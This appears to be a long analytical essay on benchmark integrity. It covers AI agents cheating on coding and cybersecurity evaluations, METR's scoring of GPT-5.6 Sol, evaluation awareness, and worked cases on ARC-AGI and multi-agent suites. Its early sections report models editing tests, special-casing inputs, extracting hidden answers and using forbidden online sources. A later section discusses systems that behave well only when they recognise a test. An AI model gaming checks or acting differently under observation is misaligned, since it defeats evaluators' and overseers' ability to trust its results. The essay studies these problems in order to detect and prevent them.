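In October 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one changed answer, but only 2.9% of similar tasks made from short contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, it passed 54%, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. Some models edited the tests, and others recognised the test inputs and treated them as special cases.

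The rates depended strongly on the conditions of the test:

- **Instructions.** On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, a looser prompt raised its rate only from 54% to 66%.
- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them restored honest performance and left some methods of cheating open.
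- **A way out.** When agents could flag a task for a human and stop, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

The rule that any pass reveals a shortcut has a small exception. According to a footnote in the conference version of *ImpossibleBench*, most of the few passes with hidden tests seemed to come from code flexible enough to handle unexpected tests. The cheating rate also doesn't measure what share of an agent's ordinary passes come from cheating, since an agent that can solve a task has less reason to cheat on it.

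Anthropic ran its own impossible tasks on newer models in 2026. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. On the tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% when the prompt discouraged cheating, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. These tasks differ from those of Zhong and colleagues, so the rates don't show whether Mythos Preview cheats less than GPT-5 did.

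### Whether reported scores contain cheating

BenchJack's results alone can't justify lowering a model's score. BenchJack was trying to break the benchmarks, while an ordinary agent tries to solve the tasks, and an exploit that nobody uses doesn't make any published score wrong. To tell whether a score should be lowered, a maintainer needs to look at what agents do in ordinary runs.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Pro in September 2026 and counted the passes in which a model had broken the rules:

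| Model | Passed tasks examined | Rule-breaking passes | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24.5% | 14.6–38.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73.5% | 59.7–83.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11.1% | 4.4–25.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 1.9% | 0.5–6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68.3% | 58.8–76.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0–3.9% |

The paper separately counts another type of unearned pass, which adds 29 tasks for GPT-5.1 Codex, two for Sol and four for Astra. GPT-5.1 Codex and Sol each passed all 104 of their tasks, so the researchers probably chose tasks that these models were known to pass. The rates therefore may not apply to the whole benchmark. The two companies' models also faced different sets of tasks, so comparisons within a company are safer than comparisons between companies.

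Cheating on this scale can reverse a ranking. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks in the Anthropic set, and Fable 5.1 passed 36. But 39 of Fable 5's passes broke the rules, compared with four of Fable 5.1's, which leaves Fable 5 with 13 legitimate passes and Fable 5.1 with 32.

Agents have also looked up existing solutions on other benchmarks. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the researchers gave agents internet access, a panel of language-model judges flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code, which the prompt had forbidden. The researchers found the detection unreliable and blocked internet access entirely. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, although about a quarter of its correct answers were fixes copied from the projects'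 version history.

The Decoder reports that every frontier model the UK's AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations. Some searched for solutions online, and others attacked systems outside the target. The institute concluded that how much a model cheats depends strongly on how developers train it, not only on its capability. Zhong and colleagues observed in 2025 that more capable models generally cheated more. The SWE-bench Pro figures fit the institute's view better, since the cheating rate rose from 2% to 68% and then fell to zero across three increasingly capable OpenAI models.

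The objection therefore holds for only some models. An exploitable benchmark may give an accurate score for Astra and a badly inflated one for Sol, and readers can't tell from a published score alone whether it is inflated. A maintainer who can't repair the scorer yet should at least have someone check a sample of passing runs for each new model.

### METR's three estimates for one model

Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, faced this question in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there are more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

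METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. On METR's standard harness, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
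| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same runs can give very different success rates depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the evaluator discards the five attempts that involved cheating.

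Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated relies on an assumption about how it would have done without the cheat. Counting them as failures assumes it would have failed every time, which is too harsh if it could have solved some of the tasks. Counting them as successes assumes it would have solved them all. Discarding them treats the remaining tasks as typical, which they won't be if the model cheats mostly on the hardest ones. In Sol's case, discarding them also left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

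METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Cheating may have affected those scores too, but it would have made Sol look stronger, so it doesn't weaken METR's conclusion.

The best solution is for the maintainer to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. If that isn't possible, publishing the score under all three treatments shows readers how much it depends on the choice of treatment. METR points out that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats, so a comparison should use the same prompts for every model.

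### Systems that recognise the test

Many safety suites, like the refusal example, measure how a system behaves rather than what it can do. In these suites, a system that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test will pass every scenario it recognises. Repairing the scorer cannot fix this additional weakness, because the scorer is correctly reporting that the system behaved well.

Scenarios can cover many subjects and still look like tests. All six requests in the refusal example come with no earlier conversation and no sign of who is asking. A system could treat any such request as a test, refuse the harmful ones and help with the rest. It would have the same row as the careful reader, and a seventh request in the same format would not distinguish the two.

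Let *b* be the rate at which a system misbehaves when it believes a situation is real, *r* the share of tests that it takes for tests, and *f* the share of real situations that it wrongly takes for tests. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, then

misbehaviour in tests = b(1 − r)

misbehaviour in real use = b(1 − f)

With *b* at 20%, *r* at 90% and *f* at 5%, the system misbehaves in 2% of tests and 19% of real situations. If more realistic scenarios reduce *r* to 50%, the rate in tests rises to 10%, about half the real rate. The two rates match when *r* equals *f*, even if both are high. For example, a system that suspects a test 90% of the time in both settings misbehaves in 2% of cases in each. The aim of realism is therefore to make tests and real use look alike, whether or not the system believes either is real.

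#### What evaluators have measured

Developers now routinely look for this. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers "evaluation awareness" alongside reward hacking (gaming a score) and sabotage. One measure is how often a model states in its reasoning or reply that it may be in a test. According to thezvi's summary in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did this more than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did. Petri, an automated tool for testing models' behaviour, gave the opposite result, but Anthropic seemed confident that this result was wrong. Because the two measures disagree about which model is more aware, neither gives a reliable value for *r*.

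METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol and reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often either occurred. A model can also notice a test without behaving differently because of it. Counting the model's statements about being tested would miss any recognition it doesn't put into words.

An auditor can measure the effect on behaviour more directly by running each scenario in two versions, one with an explicit notice that it is a test. If misbehaviour falls sharply in that version, the system adjusts its behaviour to tests, and its results on the suite need more caution. If the rates are the same, being tested may not affect the system's behaviour, or the system may have recognised both versions as tests.

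The auditor can also add a test recogniser to the reference strategies by instructing an existing model to comply with harmful requests only when it believes they are real. If this model passes a candidate scenario, the scenario contains a clue that it is a test, and the model's reasoning may show what the clue is. The scenario writer can then remove the clue and run the model on the scenario again.

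#### What realism can and cannot fix

Realistic details make it less obvious that a scenario is a test. The writer can replace placeholder names, add the earlier messages that a real conversation would have, and make temptations less contrived. Some clues come from the harness and appear in every scenario, such as an unusual set of tools or the same opening instructions. Rewriting a single scenario doesn't remove these clues, but removing one from the harness improves the whole suite.

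Other clues are much harder to remove because evaluators can't let a test cause real harm. A simulated bank transfer never reaches another bank, and a system that checks will find that out. Published scenarios can enter the training data of later models, which may then recognise them however realistic they are. A system that misbehaves only when it is certain a situation is real could pass even a perfect imitation, because it would always have some doubt. It would also behave well in much of its real use, but the suite couldn't show what it does when it is certain.

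A falling rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret. METR took some reassurance from how easy Sol's cheating was to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks tests before release can't establish whether this has happened, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

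## A worked case: the ARC-AGI series

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019 and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs. The series is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. But a system can score well without this ability by trying answers until one fits, or by practising on thousands of similar puzzles. There are three versions so far, and the foundation designed the second and third partly in response to strategies that had done well on earlier ones.

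### Program search, extra training and lookalike puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

The program that won the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force. It searched a library of hand-written grid operations for a combination that turned every example input into the right output. Most entries in the next three years worked similarly. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best scores were still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 since 2020.

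In the 2024 contest, a system that used *test-time training* scored 53.5%. Such a system trains further on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. The highest score was 55.5%, by a team called MindsAI.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids but requires longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. Longer chains make brute-force search harder because, with a library of 100 operations, there are a million possible three-step programs but a trillion six-step ones. An auditor can check whether the extra steps are enough to stop brute force by running the 2020 program on every new puzzle, and then drop the ones it solves.

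When ARC-AGI-2 launched, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for language models without extra reasoning and less than 10% for public reasoning systems. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARC Prize 2025* how quickly AI scores rose. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% by combining test-time training with large numbers of artificial puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, and a harness from the company Poetiq raised this to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

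#### Evidence that models had learned the format

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had learned the format of both versions, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence is reasoning by Gemini 3 Deep Think, which receives each puzzle as a grid of digits. The foundation's prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each digit stands for, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses.

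This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI material and recognised it from the digits alone. It doesn't show how much this helped the model's score, since the colours appear in every public puzzle and a model could learn them by reading about the benchmark. To estimate the benefit, an auditor could swap the digits at random in the private puzzles. Most of the rules would still work, so a large drop in the score would suggest that the model relied on the familiar format.

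The foundation is more worried about a strategy that needs no leaked puzzles. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, little in the private puzzles is new to the model. A private test set offers little protection if its puzzles resemble the public ones, so the foundation concluded that future private sets must differ from anything it publishes.

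### How ARC-AGI-3 admits a game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game goes through the following steps:

1. The designer writes a description, and the team reviews it before anyone builds the game. A game may not use letters, numbers or cultural conventions (such as green for "go"), and it must combine several mechanics over at least six levels. The program-length test checks that it differs from the other games.
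2. The designer builds a prototype and tries it out with colleagues.
3. A program plays at random for up to 50,000 steps to check that nobody can win a level by accident. In a second run of 1,000,000 steps, every level after the introductory one must remain unbeaten. A third run of the same length looks for crashes and other faults.
4. Another program maps the states of the game and estimates how often random play would win each level. The limit is 1 in 10,000.
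5. Ten members of the public try the game, and at least two must finish every level.
6. The foundation assigns the game to one of three sets.

The automated checks ran throughout development, so a game could go through steps 3 and 4 several times. People tested 414 candidate games, and the three sets contain 135.

#### The state graph

To map a level, the program starts from the level's opening state, takes each available action and records the resulting state. The record includes hidden information, such as counters the player can't see. If two routes lead to the same state, the program merges them. It continues until it has explored everything or reaches a limit on time or size.

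When the random runs contain too few attempts for the rule of three, the graph can confirm that a level meets the limit. It also shows which routes lead to a win and where a player can loop.

Introductory levels are exempt from the limit. The level that random play wins 1 time in 355 is one of these, the first level of the game LS20. Assuming an attempt lasts 100 steps, a run of 50,000 steps contains 500 attempts and has about a 76% chance of at least one win. According to the foundation's description, no level may be beaten in this run, so the foundation presumably exempted introductory levels there too.

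#### The human testers

The ten testers had no special training and had not seen the games before. They had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each one they finished, on top of a fee of at least $115. If fewer than two people finished a game, it went back to its designer, who could watch recordings of the attempts to see where players got stuck.

This is a fairly lenient positive control. A game that only one person in ten can finish has a 26% chance of passing, while a game that four in ten can finish has a 95% chance. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means at least two people finished each game. It doesn't mean a typical person would finish them all, although six or more people finished many of them.

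#### Private games that differ from the public ones

The public set has 25 games, which people can use to learn the format. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which carry a small risk of leaking because the models run on their developers' computers. It keeps another 55 for its contest. By contrast, ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers many puzzles to train on.

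The private games are harder than the public ones and have a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap between the two sets. As a result, a system's public score is a poor predictor of its private score, and the foundation leaves public scores off its official leaderboard. To show how little public scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying the moves of human players.

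### Making blind search expensive

The state graph limits how often random play can win, but a program with unlimited attempts would still win eventually. The scoring rule therefore takes into account how many actions a player uses. For each level,

score = min(1.15, h/a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is a human baseline, taken from roughly the middle of the testers who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Without the square, these scores would be 50% and 10%.

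On the official leaderboard, the system that took 100 actions would score nothing, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore about 4%. Later levels also count for more. In the foundation's example of a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A system that completes the first level just before the cutoff, and completes no others, scores 4% of 1/15, or less than 0.3% for the game.

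Only actions in the game count, so a system can think for any length of time between moves. It can also write its own copy of the game and search for a solution there without using any actions. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does this. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and then searches inside it for a winning sequence of actions. If a prediction is wrong, the harness stops the sequence and the model corrects its program.

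With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. This is still a search, but it would be hard to call it a shortcut, because the model has to work out the rules before it can search, and working out the rules is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure.

#### Searches that are smarter than random play

Other searches need much less understanding. In the summer of 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation held a preview contest with three public and three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those first. It scored 12.58% on the hidden games. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the states it had visited and scored 6.71%. The foundation says both explored as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination.

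A limit on how often random play succeeds doesn't measure how often such programs succeed. Suppose a level requires three correct clicks in a row, each on a different cell, and only ten of the 4,096 cells do anything. A player who clicks at random succeeds about once in 69 billion tries, while one who has learned to ignore the inactive cells succeeds about once in 1,000, a rate ten times the foundation's limit. The efficiency score still penalises the second player for the failed tries, but the admission test doesn't detect that this strategy can solve the level.

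### The harness experiment

Before the launch, the foundation also looked at how much a harness could raise a model's score. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games (LS20, FT09 and VC33) and then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen.

On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University, which let the model run code to search its record of earlier moves. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

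The foundation concluded from the model's strong performance on TR87 that it could read the grids and send valid actions. It also concluded that scores from harnesses built for specific games are a poor measure of progress towards general intelligence, because those harnesses don't reliably work on other games. The official leaderboard therefore gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. A separate community leaderboard lists scores that developers report for their own harnesses.

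The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is weaker. TR87 wasn't one of the three games that the researchers built their harnesses for, so the Duke harness worked on at least one new game. Later evidence from Zeng and colleagues also suggests that a harness can be fairly general. On DiG-bench, a set of text-based games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 of the 21 public games with their harness and 11 without it. The foundation's experiment still shows that a single score can hide a large difference between games, and that the harness can matter more than the model.

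### A doubtful sorting of the public games

Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, claims that someone can win every public ARC-AGI-3 game without intelligent exploration. The paper, published in May 2026, sorts the 25 games by the simplest strategy that supposedly wins:

| Strategy | Games |
|---|---|
| One action, chosen without looking | 10 |
| One action, after seeing what the actions do | 5 |
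| The same key at least 30 times | 1 |
| A varied series of actions | 1 |
| One action repeated 50–200 times | 8 |

There are strong reasons to doubt this claim, which would mean that the admission process had failed badly. Every game has at least six levels, and the player has to complete each one in turn, so nobody can win a game with one action. Liew's own random player also won none of the 25 games, with 200 actions in each. If one of seven possible actions won ten of the games immediately, a random player would have a 79% chance of winning at least one of them on its first move.

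A software error probably explains many of the supposed wins. Liew found that in 18 of the 25 games, a click without coordinates crashes the game engine, and the surrounding software then reports a win. Liew treats these crashes as separate from the other wins, but mentions that the software logged an error just before the recorded wins on FT09. The agent in the paper supposedly scored 21% on average, using a language model with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI later measured 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of its time, on the same games with the official harness.

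The sorting is therefore poor evidence about the games but may have revealed a flaw in the scorer. Liew confirmed the error only in a local copy of the software and didn't establish whether it affects the contest. An auditor who gets results like these should replay each winning sequence and check that the game moves on to the next level.

Liew also reports that a program scored 30% in the 2026 contest by searching for winning sequences offline and then playing them. If the offline attempts don't count as actions, the efficiency score can't penalise them. However, the paper describes the 30% both as a result on all 55 private games and as one on a subset, so this claim needs checking too.

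### Scores since the release

Models improved on ARC-AGI-3 much faster than on the first version:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March score was the highest at release. The score for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's page on that model.

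The last two rows reflect a dispute about memory that began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the official harness for part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and short notes about them but had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

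OpenAI reran the public games with two changes. The model kept its reasoning from one action to the next, and when the record grew too long, the software summarised it instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

When GPT-6 Astra came out, the foundation tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's own developer designed, including stored reasoning and summaries. The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

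| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

#### Two readings of the gap

On one reading, Astra's proper score is 62.7% and the harness accounts for the rest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW's own coverage had repeated, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

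On the other reading, the Standard harness holds the model back. OpenAI says it trains its models to remember their reasoning and uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex. A test without those settings would then measure something ordinary users never encounter.

The scores support OpenAI's view that memory matters, but stored reasoning can't be the whole explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no private reasoning to store, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 61 points. Much of that gain probably came from keeping and summarising the earlier conversation. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because a model that doesn't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness carries forward.

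The foundation now publishes both scores. The Standard scores are more suitable for comparing models from different companies, because a developer's memory features may be better or worse than its competitors'. The adapter score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. Unlike the Duke harness, the adapter contains general features that OpenAI also uses elsewhere, so it passes the test of whether a strategy works outside the suite.

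The news site EconoTimes was still reporting the same two scores on 28 October. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi described in December as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. No newer ARC-AGI-3 score had been widely reported by early that month. The score with the adapter has almost no room to improve, so only a newer model's Standard score could show much progress.

### What the screening predicted and what it missed

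The admission process worked well against blind play, the strategy it was built to screen out. There is no good evidence that blind play wins the games beyond their introductory levels, and the scoring rule gives very little credit for a lucky win. The harness experiment also gave an early warning that the same model could score near zero or near the maximum depending on the software around it.

The foundation did less about searches that fall between random play and real understanding. Its preview contest had produced two working examples, StochasticGoose and Blind Squirrel, seven months before the release, but the admission rules set a limit only for random play. Running both programs on every candidate game would have shown which games were open to informed search. It would also have given readers a useful comparison with frontier models. One search program scored 12.58% on the preview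 games, and the best frontier model scored 0.50% at release, but the games were different, so these figures don't show whether the program would have beaten the models.

A second gap is that the human testers were a positive control for the games but not for the conditions under which models played them, because a person remembers what they were thinking one move ago. The foundation could have tested the Standard harness by having a different person make each move, using only the previous players' notes. If they did badly, low scores for models would be partly a result of the harness. The foundation could also have run one model with its memory features on and off before the release, as OpenAI did four months later.

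The designers also expected AI systems to still need more actions than people after learning to complete the games. ARC Prize now says this is true only of brute-force methods. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. The efficiency score therefore still identifies brute-force methods but no longer distinguishes the best models from people.

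It is still unclear whether Astra has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Its notes track objects, rules and plans in a compact code that it made up for each game, which looks like real learning. But developers can generate practice games as easily as they once generated practice puzzles, and the private games protect against this only if their mechanics also differ from those of the practice games. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ends before the public release score at most 30% with the official harness. Newer models may score higher because they are more capable or because they have seen similar games, and we can't tell which from the published scores. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that it is general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals that most real situations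 lack.

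## A worked case: scenarios with other agents

ARC-AGI-3's designers gave each game its own rules to keep the benchmark varied. When a scenario contains other players, maintainers can instead keep the map and rules and change the players. New scenarios are then easy to produce, but changing the players doesn't always create a new test.

### How one strategy can beat many partners

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each pair plays ten rounds.

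Always defecting is the best strategy against a partner who always cooperates, one who always defects and one who flips a coin, even though the three behave very differently. In any round, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Cooperating can only earn more overall if it changes what the partner does later. A maintainer could write a hundred partners with different names, life stories and rates of cooperation, and always defecting would still be the best strategy against all of them as long as none reacted to the other player.

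Adding a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move really changes the scenario. The rules and payoffs stay the same, but against this partner always defecting earns 13 points over ten rounds, while always cooperating earns 30.

Contestants are good at finding strategies that avoid dealing with other players. From 2008 to 2010, a contest for teams of software agents used a cow-herding game designed to require coordination. *The Multi-Agent Programming Contest* (2020) reports that one team, competing unofficially, had each agent push a single cow on its own, and won. The organisers concluded that they had to enforce the behaviour they wanted, because rewarding it was not enough.

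### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) varies partners to create new tests for agents that learn by trial and error. Each Melting Pot scenario combines a setting (the map and rules) with a population of partners. Developers may train their agents in the setting as much as they like, but never with those partners. The first version had about 85 scenarios in 21 settings, with two to 16 players in each game.

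There are three kinds of scenario:

- In *resident* mode, the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them. This usually tests whether the agents' way of cooperating survives contact with outsiders.
- In *visitor* mode, the tested agents are the minority. This often tests whether they can recognise and follow the other players' customs.
- In *universalization* mode, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what happens if everyone behaves that way.

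An agent's result is the average reward of the tested players, leaving out their partners. Rewards differ greatly between games, so Leibo and colleagues rescale them for each scenario:

score = (agent's reward − worst agent's reward) / (best agent's reward − worst agent's reward)

Two agents are supposed to set the ends of this scale. One acts at random. The other, called an *exploiter*, trains directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps, with partners the other agents never see. *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of entries to a Melting Pot contest, takes the range from published baselines instead, so an entry can score above 1 or below 0.

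#### Good training results and poor test results

Some agents did well with their training partners and badly with new ones. Leibo and colleagues trained "prosocial" versions of their agents, which tried to maximise the whole group's reward instead of their own. In two coordination games, the prosocial versions of two agents did about as well in training as the selfish versions but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had only learned to cooperate, so partners who defected could take advantage of them.

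Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones on average. But in Clean Up, where apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

Universalization, where all the players are copies of one agent, revealed a different weakness. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, one type of agent did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly in this one. Some of the agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work.

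#### When the exploiter is not the best

The exploiter did not always get the highest score. In some competitive games, its partners were too strong for it to learn from, whereas ordinary agents had trained against opponents that improved at the same pace. In Clean Up and a game about sharing apple trees, exploiters failed because each one tried to maximise its own reward. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share their rewards might give a better upper bound in such games.

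*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 settings and 250 scenarios. It lists 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than random play. Using a different type of exploiter fixed this in five of them. In the other 11, an auditor can't use the exploiter as a positive control and needs another way to show that good play is possible.

The lower bound can fail too. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of its competent partners' way, while the trained agents interfered with them. This resembles the do-nothing agent's success on τ-bench. The maintainers could repair such a scenario by putting a counter between the players, as in one of the original Melting Pot kitchens, so that nobody can finish a recipe alone.

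In a coin-collecting game, the random agent did so badly that the other agents got high scores. If random play earns −90 and the best agent earns 10, an agent that earns 0 scores 90%, because it is 90% of the way from random play to the best agent. But when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

### Checking the partners but not the scenario

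Leibo and colleagues train most partners by rewarding them for particular events, and sometimes use a short program to combine several trained behaviours. One Clean Up partner, for example, cleans the river only if others are cleaning it. Before using a partner, they run it for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed players and reject it if it doesn't do what they trained it to do.

This check is useful because a scenario about stubborn partners is worthless if the partners give in. But the sample is small. A partner that behaves as intended in all 10 episodes could still fail up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. After 30 episodes without a failure, that limit drops to about 10%. The partner may also behave differently when a tested agent plays unlike any it has encountered.

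The check also doesn't show whether a strategy that already does well on the suite solves the new scenario. A partner who defects 80% of the time and one who defects 90% can both behave exactly as designed, and always defecting beats them both. The Melting Pot 2.0 protocol adds different roles for different players but doesn't require old strategies to do worse on a new scenario.

Two of its scenarios show why such a rule would help. Sixteen players grow berries in three colours, and each colour ripens faster the more of it there is. The four tested agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. Their twelve partners mostly plant green berries in one scenario and red in the other. Only the green planters make the agents go along with a colour that earns them fewer points, so the two scenarios seem to test different things. But an agent that never plants and eats whatever is ripe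 might do well in both, because the partners do the planting. Running this free rider on both scenarios would show whether they really differ.

Much of the data for such an audit already exists. Leibo and colleagues ran every trained agent on the scenarios for its setting, so they could have compared the agents' ranking on each new scenario with their ranking on the old ones.

### StarCraft battles that a script could win

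The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was for years a popular test of teamwork between learning agents. It has 14 battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier or vehicle, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. By 2022, the best methods won nearly every battle.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, suspected that the agents didn't need to look at the battlefield. In each battle, the same units started in the same places every time. If nothing else varies either, some fixed sequence of actions must be as good as any strategy that reacts to events. The researchers therefore trained agents that could see only the time step, their own number in the team and a list of the actions available to them. (The list reveals a little about the battle, because an agent can attack an enemy only if it is in range.)

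With one training method, these nearly blind agents did as well as agents with normal sight on several maps. On others they won often, though clearly less often than agents with normal sight. They failed completely with both training methods on only four maps.

A second test gave similar results. The researchers had a new network predict a trained team's estimates of its future reward without seeing anything on the battlefield. The typical error was only 5–10% of the average estimate for most of a battle, and it peaked at about 15%.

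In the new version, SMACv2, the game picks the units and their starting positions at random for each battle, and units have more realistic ranges of sight and attack. When Ellis and colleagues ran the nearly blind agents again, the agents failed to learn a good strategy on any map. Agents with normal sight won about half the time when the armies were equal in size, so those battles were winnable. Even agents with normal sight rarely won when the enemy had extra units, so the blind agents' failure on those maps is weaker evidence that the shortcut is gone.

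This comes close to the audit described here, with a named shortcut, a redesign, a retest and a positive control. However, the enemy in SMACv2 is still the built-in AI. A strategy that exploits a pattern in its behavior could win from many starting positions, so more random starts wouldn't reveal it. An auditor would have to replace the opponent to detect it.

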